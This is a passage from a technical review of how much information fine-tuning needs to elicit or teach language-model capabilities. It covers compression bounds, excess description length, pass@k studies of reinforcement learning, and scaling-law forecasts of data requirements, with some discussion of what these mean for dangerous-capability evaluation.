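Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes. Without adaptation, the pretrained models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised Olmo3-32B's score to 78.4%, and much longer programs did not do substantially better.

The results for other tasks were similar. With 3,992 bits, the smaller Olmo3-7B improved its English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, all three models reached their best scores with programs only slightly longer than 1.25 megabytes.

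Prompts gave the best results for the shortest programs, examples for medium lengths, and LoRA updates for the longest. But the LoRA updates in this comparison were much larger than 13 numbers. TinyLoRA suggests that parameter updates could also be competitive at short lengths, although a fair comparison would have to count the code that applies the update. At eight bits per character, even a 500-character script is 4,000 bits, almost 20 times the length of the 208-bit update.

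Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 × 10⁶ bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its best score on GSM8K and 2.5 × 10⁷ bits on IFEval. SmolLM3, with three billion parameters, kept improving on GSM8K up to 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per parameter. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10⁴ bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference for either model. Post-training also raised the best scores, for example from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 on GSM8K.

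So post-training may do much of the elicitation in advance, and a measurement on a pretrained model could greatly overstate how much information someone would need to adapt the finished assistant. The size of this effect is uncertain, however, because the post-training data for both models included the training questions for both tests, and nobody would deliberately include such questions for a dangerous task.

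Similarly, in the TinyLoRA results, training 196 parameters recovered 87% of the 7B Instruct model's gap but only 29% of the 7B Math model's. This may be partly because the Instruct model had already been trained to follow instructions.

### Why nobody can measure the shortest program

All of these lengths are upper bounds, since a shorter program may exist. Checking this by brute force for the 4,358-bit program would mean trying about 2⁴³⁵⁸ shorter programs. Some of them would run forever, and no general method can tell in advance which ones.

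No shortcut can compute task complexity in general either, because it fails even for the task of printing a particular string of digits. If a method could compute the length of the shortest program for any string, someone could use it to write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. But this search program would be only a few thousand bits long, and it would print a string that needs a program of more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the method can't exist.

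The choice of programming language also matters when the lengths are short. Changing the language shifts every length by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for a megabyte but could be large compared with 4,000 bits. The difference between a kilobyte and a megabyte is therefore meaningful, but the difference between 3,992 and 4,358 bits probably isn't.

Chen and colleagues (2025) trained only a model's output layer and found that this wasn't enough to perform well on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K. They concluded that reasoning needs more than superficial knowledge. But when Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested this method on Olmo3-7B, it produced long, inaccurate programs, while other methods produced shorter and more accurate ones. The earlier result therefore showed the limits of one training method and was little evidence of how accessible the ability was.

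Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying their framework to the release of model weights. The information a model contains about a dangerous task would be *C*(*T_δ*) − *C*(*T_δ* | *θ*), and if this were small, publishing the weights would not make the task much easier. Nobody can currently measure the first term, because that requires finding short programs that do the task without any pretrained model. Even with an upper bound on each term, subtracting one from the other would not give an upper or lower bound on the difference.

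### What a small update guarantees

A small update does allow one kind of guarantee about how well a trained model will do on new problems. A model with billions of adjustable weights could in principle memorise the answers to its training problems. With 7,500 training problems, a 208-bit update has room for only about 0.03 bits per problem, so it can't memorise much. Statisticians use this limit to derive the guarantee, which is called a compression bound.

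First, take a single setting of the 13 numbers, chosen before anyone looks at the problems. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives the chance that the model's score on *m* random problems is higher than its true average by more than *ε*. That chance is at most *e*^(−2*mε*²). Training, however, chooses the setting after seeing the problems, so the guarantee has to cover all 2²⁰⁸ settings at once. Adding up the chances gives at most 2²⁰⁸*e*^(−2*mε*²). For 95% confidence, we set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *ε*:

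$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{208\ln 2+\ln 20}{2\times 7{,}500}}=\sqrt{\frac{144.2+3.0}{15{,}000}}\approx 0.099$$

With 95% confidence, the model's accuracy on new problems is at most about 10 points lower than on its training problems. If it solves 91% of the training problems, it should solve at least about 81% of new ones.

The result depends mainly on the number of bits per training problem. With 7,500 problems, the bound becomes useless at around 21,600 bits, where the gap it allows reaches 100 points. That is about 1,350 numbers at 16 bits each, so an ordinary LoRA is far too large for the bound to be useful. Models with larger updates may still do well on new problems, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

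The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- The training problems and the new problems must be independent random draws from the same source. The bound says nothing about harder problems or other subjects.
- The base model and the way of encoding the update must not depend on the training problems. If Qwen saw GSM8K problems during pretraining, this assumption fails.
- The model must give one fixed answer to each problem. If it samples its answers at random, the bound needs an extra term.

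The search over learning rates doesn't affect the bound, because the bound covers every possible setting of the 13 numbers, however the researchers found it.

A separate test set usually gives a better estimate of accuracy. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and for a model chosen without looking at them, the same inequality gives a margin of about 3.4 percentage points. The compression bound is mainly useful for explaining why such a small update couldn't have succeeded by memorising.

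Zhu and colleagues extended this approach to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Their formula includes terms for randomly sampled answers and for updates whose length isn't fixed in advance. For the 208-bit example, with 64 sampled answers per problem, the formula gives 11.6 points instead of 9.9.

They applied it to Qwen3.5-4B in four areas: mathematics, programming, general knowledge, and writing database queries. They trained a teacher with an ordinary LoRA, then distilled it into a TinyLoRA student and rounded each trained number to one of five levels, which takes about 2.3 bits per number. The students kept 84% to 97% of the teachers' accuracy. The accuracy guaranteed with 95% confidence was 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy.

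These updates were larger than 208 bits, but the training sets were larger too, with about 440,000 to 2.5 million problems. In every area except database queries, the part of the penalty that depends on update size was 7 to 8 points. Under the formula, this implies updates of roughly 6,000 to 9,000 bits, or about a kilobyte. When Zhu and colleagues applied an ordinary LoRA directly to the same model, the bounds were useless. They note that nobody has shown that such small updates would preserve performance in much larger models, and that the guarantee fails if the problems in use differ from those in training.

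Zhu and colleagues' bounds guarantee that the trained model does better on new problems of the same kind. They don't establish the paper's conclusion that training gave the base model new capabilities, because a model that had only learned the required answer format would also do better. In the general-knowledge tasks, for instance, a correct answer counted only if the model put it in a marked box. A kilobyte also leaves little room for new knowledge, so it seems more likely that most of the gain came from abilities Qwen3.5-4B already had.

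## How can eliciting an existing capability be told apart from teaching a new one?

Elicitation and teaching can improve a model's score by the same amount, so the score alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Donoway and colleagues designed excess description length (EDL) to distinguish them. It estimates how many bits of generalisable information a model absorbs from its training data. Elicitation should take few bits compared with teaching. Researchers can compute EDL from ordinary training logs.

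### Counting the bits

During training, the program records the model's loss on each example, which measures how poorly the model predicted the right answer. If the model gave that answer a probability of *p*, the loss is −log₂ *p* bits, which is also the number of bits needed to encode the answer for someone who has the same model.

Donoway and colleagues explain the next step with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a set of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. They have identical copies of a model and have agreed on how to train it. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's current predictions and sends it. Bob decodes it, and both of them train on that example, so their copies stay identical. Alice then encodes the second answer with the updated model, and so on. At the end Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights.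 The total length of her messages is the description length of the answers:

$$\mathrm{MDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$$

Here ℓ(*θ*ᵢ₋₁; *xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) is the loss on answer *yᵢ* to question *xᵢ* just before the model trains on it.

Some of these bits taught the model nothing general. They went on details that no model could predict, and the trained model would have to pay for such details again on every new example. Its average loss on held-out examples, *L*_test, estimates that continuing cost. EDL subtracts it once for each training example:

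$$\mathrm{EDL}=\mathrm{MDL}-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^{*})$$

The final weights *θ*\* may come from many passes through the data, but the sum uses losses from the first pass only. Whitney and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar quantity that subtracts the lowest loss any setting of the weights could reach, but that loss is rarely known.

Suppose two models each train on five examples. The first has losses of 4, 2, 1, 0.6 and 0.5 bits and a final test loss of 0.5 bits, so its EDL is 8.1 − 5 × 0.5 = 5.6 bits. The second has losses of 4, 4, 3.9, 3.8 and 3.7 bits and a final test loss of 3.6 bits, so its EDL is 19.4 − 5 × 3.6 = 1.4 bits.

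The second model absorbed less information only because it has hardly learned anything yet. It might need 1,000 examples to reduce its loss to 0.5. If the loss fell linearly over those examples, the average excess would be 1.75 bits and the EDL about 1,750 bits, roughly 300 times the first model's total. So EDL can separate the two cases only if we compare the models at equal performance, rather than after an equal number of examples.

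The way EDL grows is also informative. The loss on each new example is a rough estimate of the test loss at that point, so we can work out EDL per example as the training set grows:

| Training examples | First model, bits per example | Second model, bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.28 |

Donoway and colleagues predict these two patterns in general. EDL per example should fall as the dataset grows if training elicits an existing ability, but should rise for a while before falling if training teaches a new one.

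### What the simple cases predict

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified cases to show what EDL measures. The easiest has random labels. If a coin flip decides every answer, each one takes one bit to encode during training, and each new one still takes one bit afterwards, so the EDL is zero. Memorising the training answers doesn't change this, because they contain no information about the new ones. Researchers can therefore check an EDL measurement by shuffling the labels of a real dataset, which should bring its EDL down to about zero.

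In elicitation, the model is like a learner that already has eight rules and needs only one example to find out which applies. If each rule gives a different answer on that example, the example adds 3 bits to the EDL.

Donoway and colleagues make a mistake when they extend this to labels with few possible values. They claim that the mutual information between a label and the rule, which is how much the label reveals about the rule on average, can be as large as log₂ *m* for *m* rules even when the label's entropy is small. That is impossible, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable:

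$$I(Y;h)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid h)\le H(Y)$$

A yes-or-no label has an entropy of at most one bit, so on average it reveals at most one bit about the rule. A surprising label can reveal much more. Suppose that one of the eight rules predicts "yes" and the other seven predict "no". A "yes" then provides 3 bits and identifies the rule, but it occurs only one time in eight. A "no" provides 0.19 bits and eliminates one rule. The average is 0.54 bits per label.

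This mistake doesn't affect the definition of EDL. It also matters little for most fine-tuning of language models, because a written demonstration has far more than two possible values and can easily carry hundreds of bits.

Teaching resembles the learner that must see each of *K* separate concepts at least once. If seeing a concept reduces the loss on it by *Δ* bits, then after *n* examples

$$\mathrm{EDL}\approx K\Delta\left[1-\left(1+\frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right]$$

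With 100 equally likely concepts and *Δ* = 4 bits, the formula gives these values:

| Training examples | Concepts seen, on average | EDL in bits | Bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 63 | 106 | 1.06 |
| 179 | 83 | 214 | 1.19 |
| 519 | more than 99 | 386 | 0.74 |

EDL per example rises at first because each new concept helps the model answer more of the test questions, while after the earliest examples the model has still learned almost none of the concepts. Seeing all 100 concepts takes about 519 random draws on average, including 100 to find the last one.

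By Donoway and colleagues' formula, EDL per example peaks at about 1.79*K* examples, which here is 179. At that point the model still hasn't seen about 17 of the concepts, although the paper describes the peak as coming near complete coverage. A downturn in the curve therefore doesn't show that the model has learned everything the task requires.

Learning the answer format can hide the difference between the two patterns. Suppose a task has 1,000 concepts, again worth 4 bits each, and the model also learns 20 bits about the format from the first few examples. EDL per example would fall from about 2.0 bits at 10 examples to 0.4 at 100, then rise to about 1.1 at 1,000. Someone who stopped at 100 examples would see only the fall and conclude that the ability was latent. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

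### Testing the measure on real models

*Bits That Count*, a companion paper from ICML 2026, reports the experiments, which cover arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large share of a model's maximum performance. To reach comparable performance, eliciting a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one.

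Donoway and colleagues summarise the main results from Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a smaller-scale model, TinyStories-1B. As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily when fine-tuning elicited an existing capability, but rose at first when it taught a new one. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero, as it should.

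In the most convincing experiment, researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, and then measured how much information it needed for the target task. Pre-teaching cut the information thresholds by a factor of 10 to 100 and turned a teaching-like pattern into an elicitation-like one. This is better evidence than a comparison between, say, arithmetic and reading comprehension, because those tasks differ in many ways besides how much the model already knows. The reduction applies only to the final stage, because the model had already absorbed the information about multiplication in the earlier one.

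Donoway and colleagues also report when a LoRA starts to do worse than full fine-tuning. The threshold was around 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter for elicitation, and more than 1 bit for teaching. If a task's EDL is known, it may therefore be possible to predict whether a given LoRA is big enough. For example, if the threshold for teaching were exactly 1 bit, roughly 100,000 trained parameters would be enough for a teaching task with an EDL of 100,000 bits.

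Storage limits can't fully explain these thresholds. A LoRA that can store 1 bit per parameter when it learns a new capability should also be able to store 0.1 bits per parameter when it elicits an existing one. Very small LoRAs may be hard to train for other reasons. Donoway and colleagues treat the thresholds' theoretical basis and exact values as open questions.

Other measurements also suggest caution about using bits per parameter to classify a training run. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) describes LoRAs that trained Qwen3.5-2B to recognise which identifiers, such as ISBN book numbers, belonged to a list. Memorising an arbitrary list is clearly teaching, yet the LoRAs stored only about 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter, so a figure of 0.2 bits doesn't rule out teaching. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), full fine-tuning stored 3.95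 bits per parameter. Both studies measured how much the weights stored, not the point at which a LoRA falls behind, so they don't contradict the thresholds.

### What EDL depends on

EDL depends on the training procedure as well as the model. Suppose the first model from the worked example trains with a lower learning rate, so that its losses on the first pass are 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.8 and 2.4 bits. After more passes through the same five examples, it reaches the same test loss of 0.5 bits. Its EDL is now 16 − 2.5 = 13.5 bits instead of 5.6, although it started with the same knowledge and ended with the same performance. Because a high EDL may only mean that the procedure was inefficient, researchers should keep the procedure fixed when they compare tasks or models.

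A single run also gives only an estimate of the total, which depends on which examples the researchers drew and in what order. Donoway and colleagues suggest reporting how much the total varies, particularly for small datasets.

Another problem is that EDL averages over the test distribution. If a newly learned rule saves 4 bits on 1% of the questions, it raises the average improvement by only about 0.04 bits per example. Those questions may be the ones that matter for safety, so it would be better to measure the dangerous part of a task separately.

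Comparing two runs at equal performance also requires both to reach it. If every attempt to train a model on a dangerous task falls short, EDL can measure how much those runs absorbed, but not how much a successful run would have needed. The parameter counts in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* have the same limitation, because they also come from successful runs.

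Finally, Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for supervised fine-tuning. EDL adds up the model's losses on answers that somebody supplies, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and receives only rewards. Researchers who study reinforcement learning have mostly used a different test.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

The usual test gives the untrained model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem in 256 attempts, then a trained model that solves it in one may only have become more reliable. The standard measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

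$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare Qwen2.5 and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, grew. In mathematics this usually happened at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at *k* = 128.

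Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training it always solves one and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 50%, while its pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw a milder version within a single training run, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

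Yue and colleagues also checked whether the untrained models were reaching right answers by luck. The untrained model gave at least one answer with correct reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and for five of the six hardest on AIME 2024, leaving out one ambiguous case. The results showed the same pattern in programming, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by guessing. In a check of only two problems, they found that the untrained model was about as likely to write the trained model's solutions as the ones it tends to write itself.

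Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes existing reasoning more reliable but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. Their results are strong evidence that most of the improvement in the models they tested was elicitation, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can't teach anything new. They leave open whether training on a larger scale could take a model beyond the abilities it started with.

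Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can learn to solve some new problems even while its overall pass@256 falls. In a typical training run, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, the model's success rate on that problem is probably already high enough for pass@256 to be close to 100%. Further training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers less varied, which can reduce pass@256 on other problems. These losses can outweigh the gains from newly solved problems.

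Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) on two harder tests barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

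That last finding needs a comparison with chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% probability of failing 256 times in a row. About 40% of such problems would therefore seem to become solvable if the same untrained model were tested again.

Chen and colleagues' experiment with restricted training is more persuasive. They updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, and its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the untrained model's. Methods that only compare a model's attempts with one another can't learn from such problems, but one that penalises every wrong answer can make the failed attempts less likely, which leaves more room for approaches the model rarely tries. The result shows that a different procedure can avoid the decline that Yue and colleagues observed, but it leaves open whether the model learned new reasoning or became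 more likely to use reasoning it already had but very rarely used.

Results from longer training are mixed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites ProRL, in which prolonged training kept expanding what a model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems but levelled off on others. The survey attributes many of the apparent conflicts in this literature to how well the starting model already suited the task. That seems plausible, since a model that can already solve most of a test's problems when given 256 attempts at each has little room to show anything new.

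The order of training may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after supervised training on the same questions improved pass@1 but not pass@*k* at larger *k*. When reinforcement learning started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, it improved both pass@1 and pass@32. Training order can't fully explain the disagreement, because Yue and colleagues also started from pretrained models in their mathematics experiments. Their curves often crossed only at tens or hundreds of attempts, so an improvement at 32 attempts may not last at 256.

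*KARL* (2026) has the same problem with even fewer attempts. It describes an agent that searches for information, built on GLM 4.5 Air. After reinforcement learning, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the original model's best in 16. The researchers cite this as evidence of new capabilities, along with training questions that went from no successes in 16 attempts to some. But greater reliability could produce the same results. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 28% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 30%, it has a 51% chance in two.

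Other researchers have looked inside the models. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed which outputs a model produced without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning moved no single weight by as much as 1% of the typical spread of the original weights. Both findings fit the view that reinforcement learning mostly elicits existing capabilities. But many tiny changes can together carry a lot of information, and a model can presumably learn something new without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

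Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, could raise performance even at large *k*. Their example was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on solutions from R1. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise concludes that ordinary reinforcement learning mainly strengthens already reliable solutions, and that finding new ones requires an added mechanism such as distillation, search, tools or a curriculum of graded problems.

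This complicates the usual interpretation of the s1 and LIMO results, which also came from training a model on solutions from stronger ones. The small number of examples suggests that the ability was latent, but the examples are long enough that they could also have taught some new methods. Comparing the trained models with their starting models at large *k* would help show how much of the improvement was elicitation.

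### A matter of degree

Pass@*k* alone can't sharply separate old abilities from new ones. A language model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so any model would solve any problem with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their comparison to realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024, so their boundary between old and new abilities depends on the choice of *k*.

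Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in a trillion attempts, so nobody would ever see it succeed. But it would solve similar five-step problems 3% of the time, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to work. If training on the shorter problems raised its accuracy on each step to 90%, it would solve the 40-step problem 1.5% of the time, and its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) would be 98%. By any practical test the model would have a new ability, even though it could already do every step before training.

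The same example suggests why reinforcement learning so often looks like elicitation. A right-or-wrong reward provides one bit of information per attempt when a model succeeds half the time, but only about 0.011 bits on average when it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. The model therefore learns fastest from problems it can already solve fairly often, and it learns to solve harder ones only if something, such as training on a series of easier problems, first raises its success rate on them.

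EDL also varies by degree. Suppose a model already knows 90 of the 100 concepts in the coverage example. Its curve of EDL per example rises and falls in the same way but is a tenth as high, and the model absorbs at most 40 bits instead of 400. The shape of the curve indicates teaching, but the small number of bits looks more like elicitation. *Bits That Count* found a large gap between teaching and elicitation, but that may be partly because it used tasks that the models either mostly knew or mostly didn't. Real tasks will often fall in between.

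For someone worried about misuse, the right *k* depends on how much work each attempt takes. An attacker who can check a program automatically can run 1,000 attempts and keep the one that works, so a model with a low success rate may be dangerous even before reinforcement learning. But if each attempt takes weeks of laboratory work, reinforcement learning that raises the success rate from 1% to 50% greatly increases the danger, even if the original model could already produce every successful answer.

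A latent capability may also be hard to elicit even if it takes few examples, since 20 expert demonstrations of a rare skill may be harder to get than 10,000 freely available examples of a common one.

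## Can the data requirement be predicted before training?

Suppose an expert needs a working day to write one demonstration of a long laboratory procedure. Thirty demonstrations would take six working weeks, and 3,000 would take about twelve years. If the task is dangerous, the demonstrations are also hazardous to write down and store. An evaluator may therefore have only a few dozen. If the model still fails after training on them, the evaluator needs to know whether it would take another hundred or another hundred thousand, and a forecast is the only way to find out without collecting the data.

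### A forecast from 32 labelled examples

Je and Raffel measured training curves for 30 tasks and also looked for a way to predict a task's data requirement from a small labelled sample, without fine-tuning on the task.

They first reduce each curve to one number. They rescale accuracy so that 0 is the untrained model's score and 1 is the best attainable score, which they take to be human performance or the best fine-tuned result, whichever is higher. They plot this rescaled accuracy *f* against the number of examples *n* on a logarithmic scale, *x* = log *n* / log 5,000, which runs from 0 at one example to 1 at 5,000. A task's data efficiency is the area under the curve:

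$$\mathrm{AUC}=\int_0^1 f(x)\,dx$$

A large area means accuracy rises early. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the areas ranged from 0.165 for yes-or-no questions about a passage to 0.770 for a puzzle about the timing of events.

Je and Raffel use gradients to predict the area. The gradient for an example is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases the model's loss on that example the most. Two gradients have a cosine similarity of 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. When most pairs point in similar directions, one change to the model helps with many examples at once, so fine-tuning should need little data. When they point in opposing directions, the examples have less in common. This resembles the difference between choosing among rules the model already has and learning many separate concepts, though Je and Raffel don't describe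 it that way.

The procedure runs the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled questions and finds the tenth on which it is least confident. Someone then labels 32 of those, and the median similarity over all pairs is the predictor, called CoS-Low. A straight line converts it into a predicted area, which for the Llama model is

$$\mathrm{AUC}'=0.310+0.545\times\text{CoS-Low}$$

Finally, they assume that the curve has the form *f*(*x*) = *x*ᵖ and choose *p* to give the predicted area. The number of examples needed to close a share *y* of the gap is then

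$$n=5{,}000^{\,y^{\,\mathrm{AUC}'/(1-\mathrm{AUC}')}}$$

A CoS-Low of 0.35, for instance, gives an area of 0.50, and closing 80% of the gap should take 5,000^0.8, or about 910 examples.

Je and Raffel predicted the area for each task from a line fitted to the other 29 tasks, with an average error of 0.086. In the example above, an error of that size would move the forecast from 910 to about 500 or about 1,440, which is good enough for planning a budget.

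Simpler predictors did worse than CoS-Low. The average error was 0.124 for the same similarity measured on randomly chosen examples, 0.130 for the size of the gradients, and 0.133 for the model's confidence. The weakest baseline, which assumes no improvement before 5,000 examples, is easy to beat, with an error of 0.391. A fairer baseline is to guess, for each task, the average area of the other 29. This gives an error of about 0.128, calculated from the areas that Je and Raffel list. The simpler predictors were therefore about as accurate as guessing the average, while CoS-Low reduced the error by about a third. That reduction may be slightly overstated, because Je and Raffel compared several confidence cut-offs on the same tasks.

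Forecasting could still save a lot of labelling or several training runs. To close 80% of the gap, a team that labelled 5,000 examples at the start would label 3,209 too many on average. A team that followed the forecast would label 748 too many and need about one extra training run, compared with four for a team that increased its data step by step.

CoS-Low was also the best predictor for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, but the relationship was weaker. The line also differed between models, with a slope of 0.797 for Mistral. Fitting a line for a new model requires fine-tuning it on many tasks at several data sizes, although the line can then be used for later tasks. When Je and Raffel applied the Llama line to ten further tasks, two of which were mixtures of the original tasks, the average error rose to 0.109.

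For dangerous capabilities, the main problem is that the formula can't return an estimate above 5,000 examples, so an evaluator can't use it to learn that a model needs a hundred thousand examples rather than a hundred. The formula assumes that the model reaches its best performance within 5,000 examples. On two broad tests, one of medical knowledge and one covering 57 subjects, the model was still below about 75% of human performance after 10,000 examples, and the forecasts were worse.

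A low CoS-Low is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the model has nearly mastered the task and has little left to gain. This is why the average fell from 0.210 to 0.095 after training on 500 examples. Most of the tasks were classification or multiple-choice questions with short answers, for which 2,500 unlabelled questions are easy to find. It may be harder to find that many examples of a task like a month-long engineering project.

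### Fine-tuning scaling laws

An older approach is to fit a formula to the results of training runs and extend it. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much data pretraining saves. They pretrained models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and compared them with models of the same size trained on Python alone. The effective data transferred, *D_T*, is the extra Python that the second kind of model would need to reach the same loss. They found

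$$D_T=k\,D_F^{\,\alpha}N^{\beta}$$

where *D_F* is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and *N* is the number of parameters. For English to Python, *k* was about 19,000, *α* was 0.18 and *β* was 0.38. With 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters, the formula gives about 140 million characters, or some 470 times the fine-tuning data. (Their example from the measured curves puts it nearer 1,000 times.) Since *β* is about twice *α*, making the model ten times larger is worth about as much as a hundred times more fine-tuning data.

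The formula fits only when data are scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as at most a tenth of the data a model needs to come within 1% of its best performance. With more data than that, pretraining made the smallest models perform worse. Hernandez and colleagues tested only Python and measured only loss, and they note that task accuracy is harder to describe with a simple equation.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, predicted the loss itself. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarisation, and proposed

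$$L(X,D)=\frac{A}{X^{\alpha}D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, *X* is another factor such as model size, and *E* is the loss that no amount of data removes. The exponent *β* determines how quickly the loss falls as examples are added. If *β* were 0.1, halving the removable part of the loss would take 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many examples. The exponents varied a lot between tasks, and *β* was often much higher for full fine-tuning than for LoRA. As Je and Raffel point out, nobody knows these values until they have fine-tuned on the task in question, which the forecast was supposed to make unnecessary.

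With small datasets the formula has another problem. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models on 200 to 1.6 million examples and found that the loss often falls slowly at first, then more steeply. They added a term for what the model already knows, *D_l*, which they call the pre-learned data size:

$$L(D)=\frac{B}{D_l+D^{\beta}}+E$$

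Suppose *D_l* is 100 and *β* is 0.5. Going from 10 examples to 100 reduces the removable loss by 6%, while going from 100,000 to a million reduces it by 62%. Someone with only a few dozen examples would see the flat part of the curve and might conclude that more data would hardly help. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts get worse when every observed point lies in the flat part.

*LENSLLM* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the pre-learned term with a quantity computed from the model's gradients. It also derives an upper bound on the loss, which the researchers use to explain the two phases. They claim the theory predicts when the steeper phase begins. But an upper bound only limits how high the loss can be, so the actual loss could start falling steeply much earlier.

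Researchers haven't settled on a formula. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits one with a term for the part of the gap between pretraining and fine-tuning data that more pretraining can't close, but says other forms might predict better. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) notes that existing laws for dense retrieval, a kind of neural search, assume the model sees each example once. These laws can't describe overfitting from repeated passes, which are normal when examples are scarce.

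### Forecasting an ability from weaker models

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Every model below a certain scale scores at chance, so these scores can't be used to predict when the ability will appear. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that the more fine-tuning data is used, the weaker the models in which it appears.

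They measure a model's strength by its pretraining loss *L*, where lower is stronger. The score stays at a floor *b* until the loss falls below a threshold *τ*, then rises in a straight line. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples *D*:

$$\text{score}=a\,\max(\tau(D)-L,\,0)+b,\qquad \tau(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

To make a forecast, Snell and colleagues fine-tune weak models on datasets of several sizes and fit the formula to the scores. They then reduce *D*, the dataset size, to the small number of examples that fit in a prompt. The formula gives the pretraining loss at which a future model should begin to succeed from a prompt alone.

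They fitted the formula to versions of a three-billion-parameter model saved during pretraining, and checked it against 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. The predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats (a unit of loss) of the true one on all four tests. They then withheld the stronger saved versions to see how early the forecast would have worked. It worked up to 4.3 times ahead in training compute on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and up to 3.9 times ahead on GSM8K, though one GSM8K forecast failed between two that succeeded. It worked only 2.3 times ahead on a grammar test and 1.9 times ahead on a common-sense test.

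Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they couldn't check. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems in a difficult programming test. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta kept scaling up on the same data.

The formula could also estimate a data requirement for a model with a known pretraining loss, by giving the smallest *D* at which the score should rise above the floor. But rising above the floor is a very low target, and Snell and colleagues tested extending the formula to fewer examples, not more.

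### How an extrapolation goes wrong

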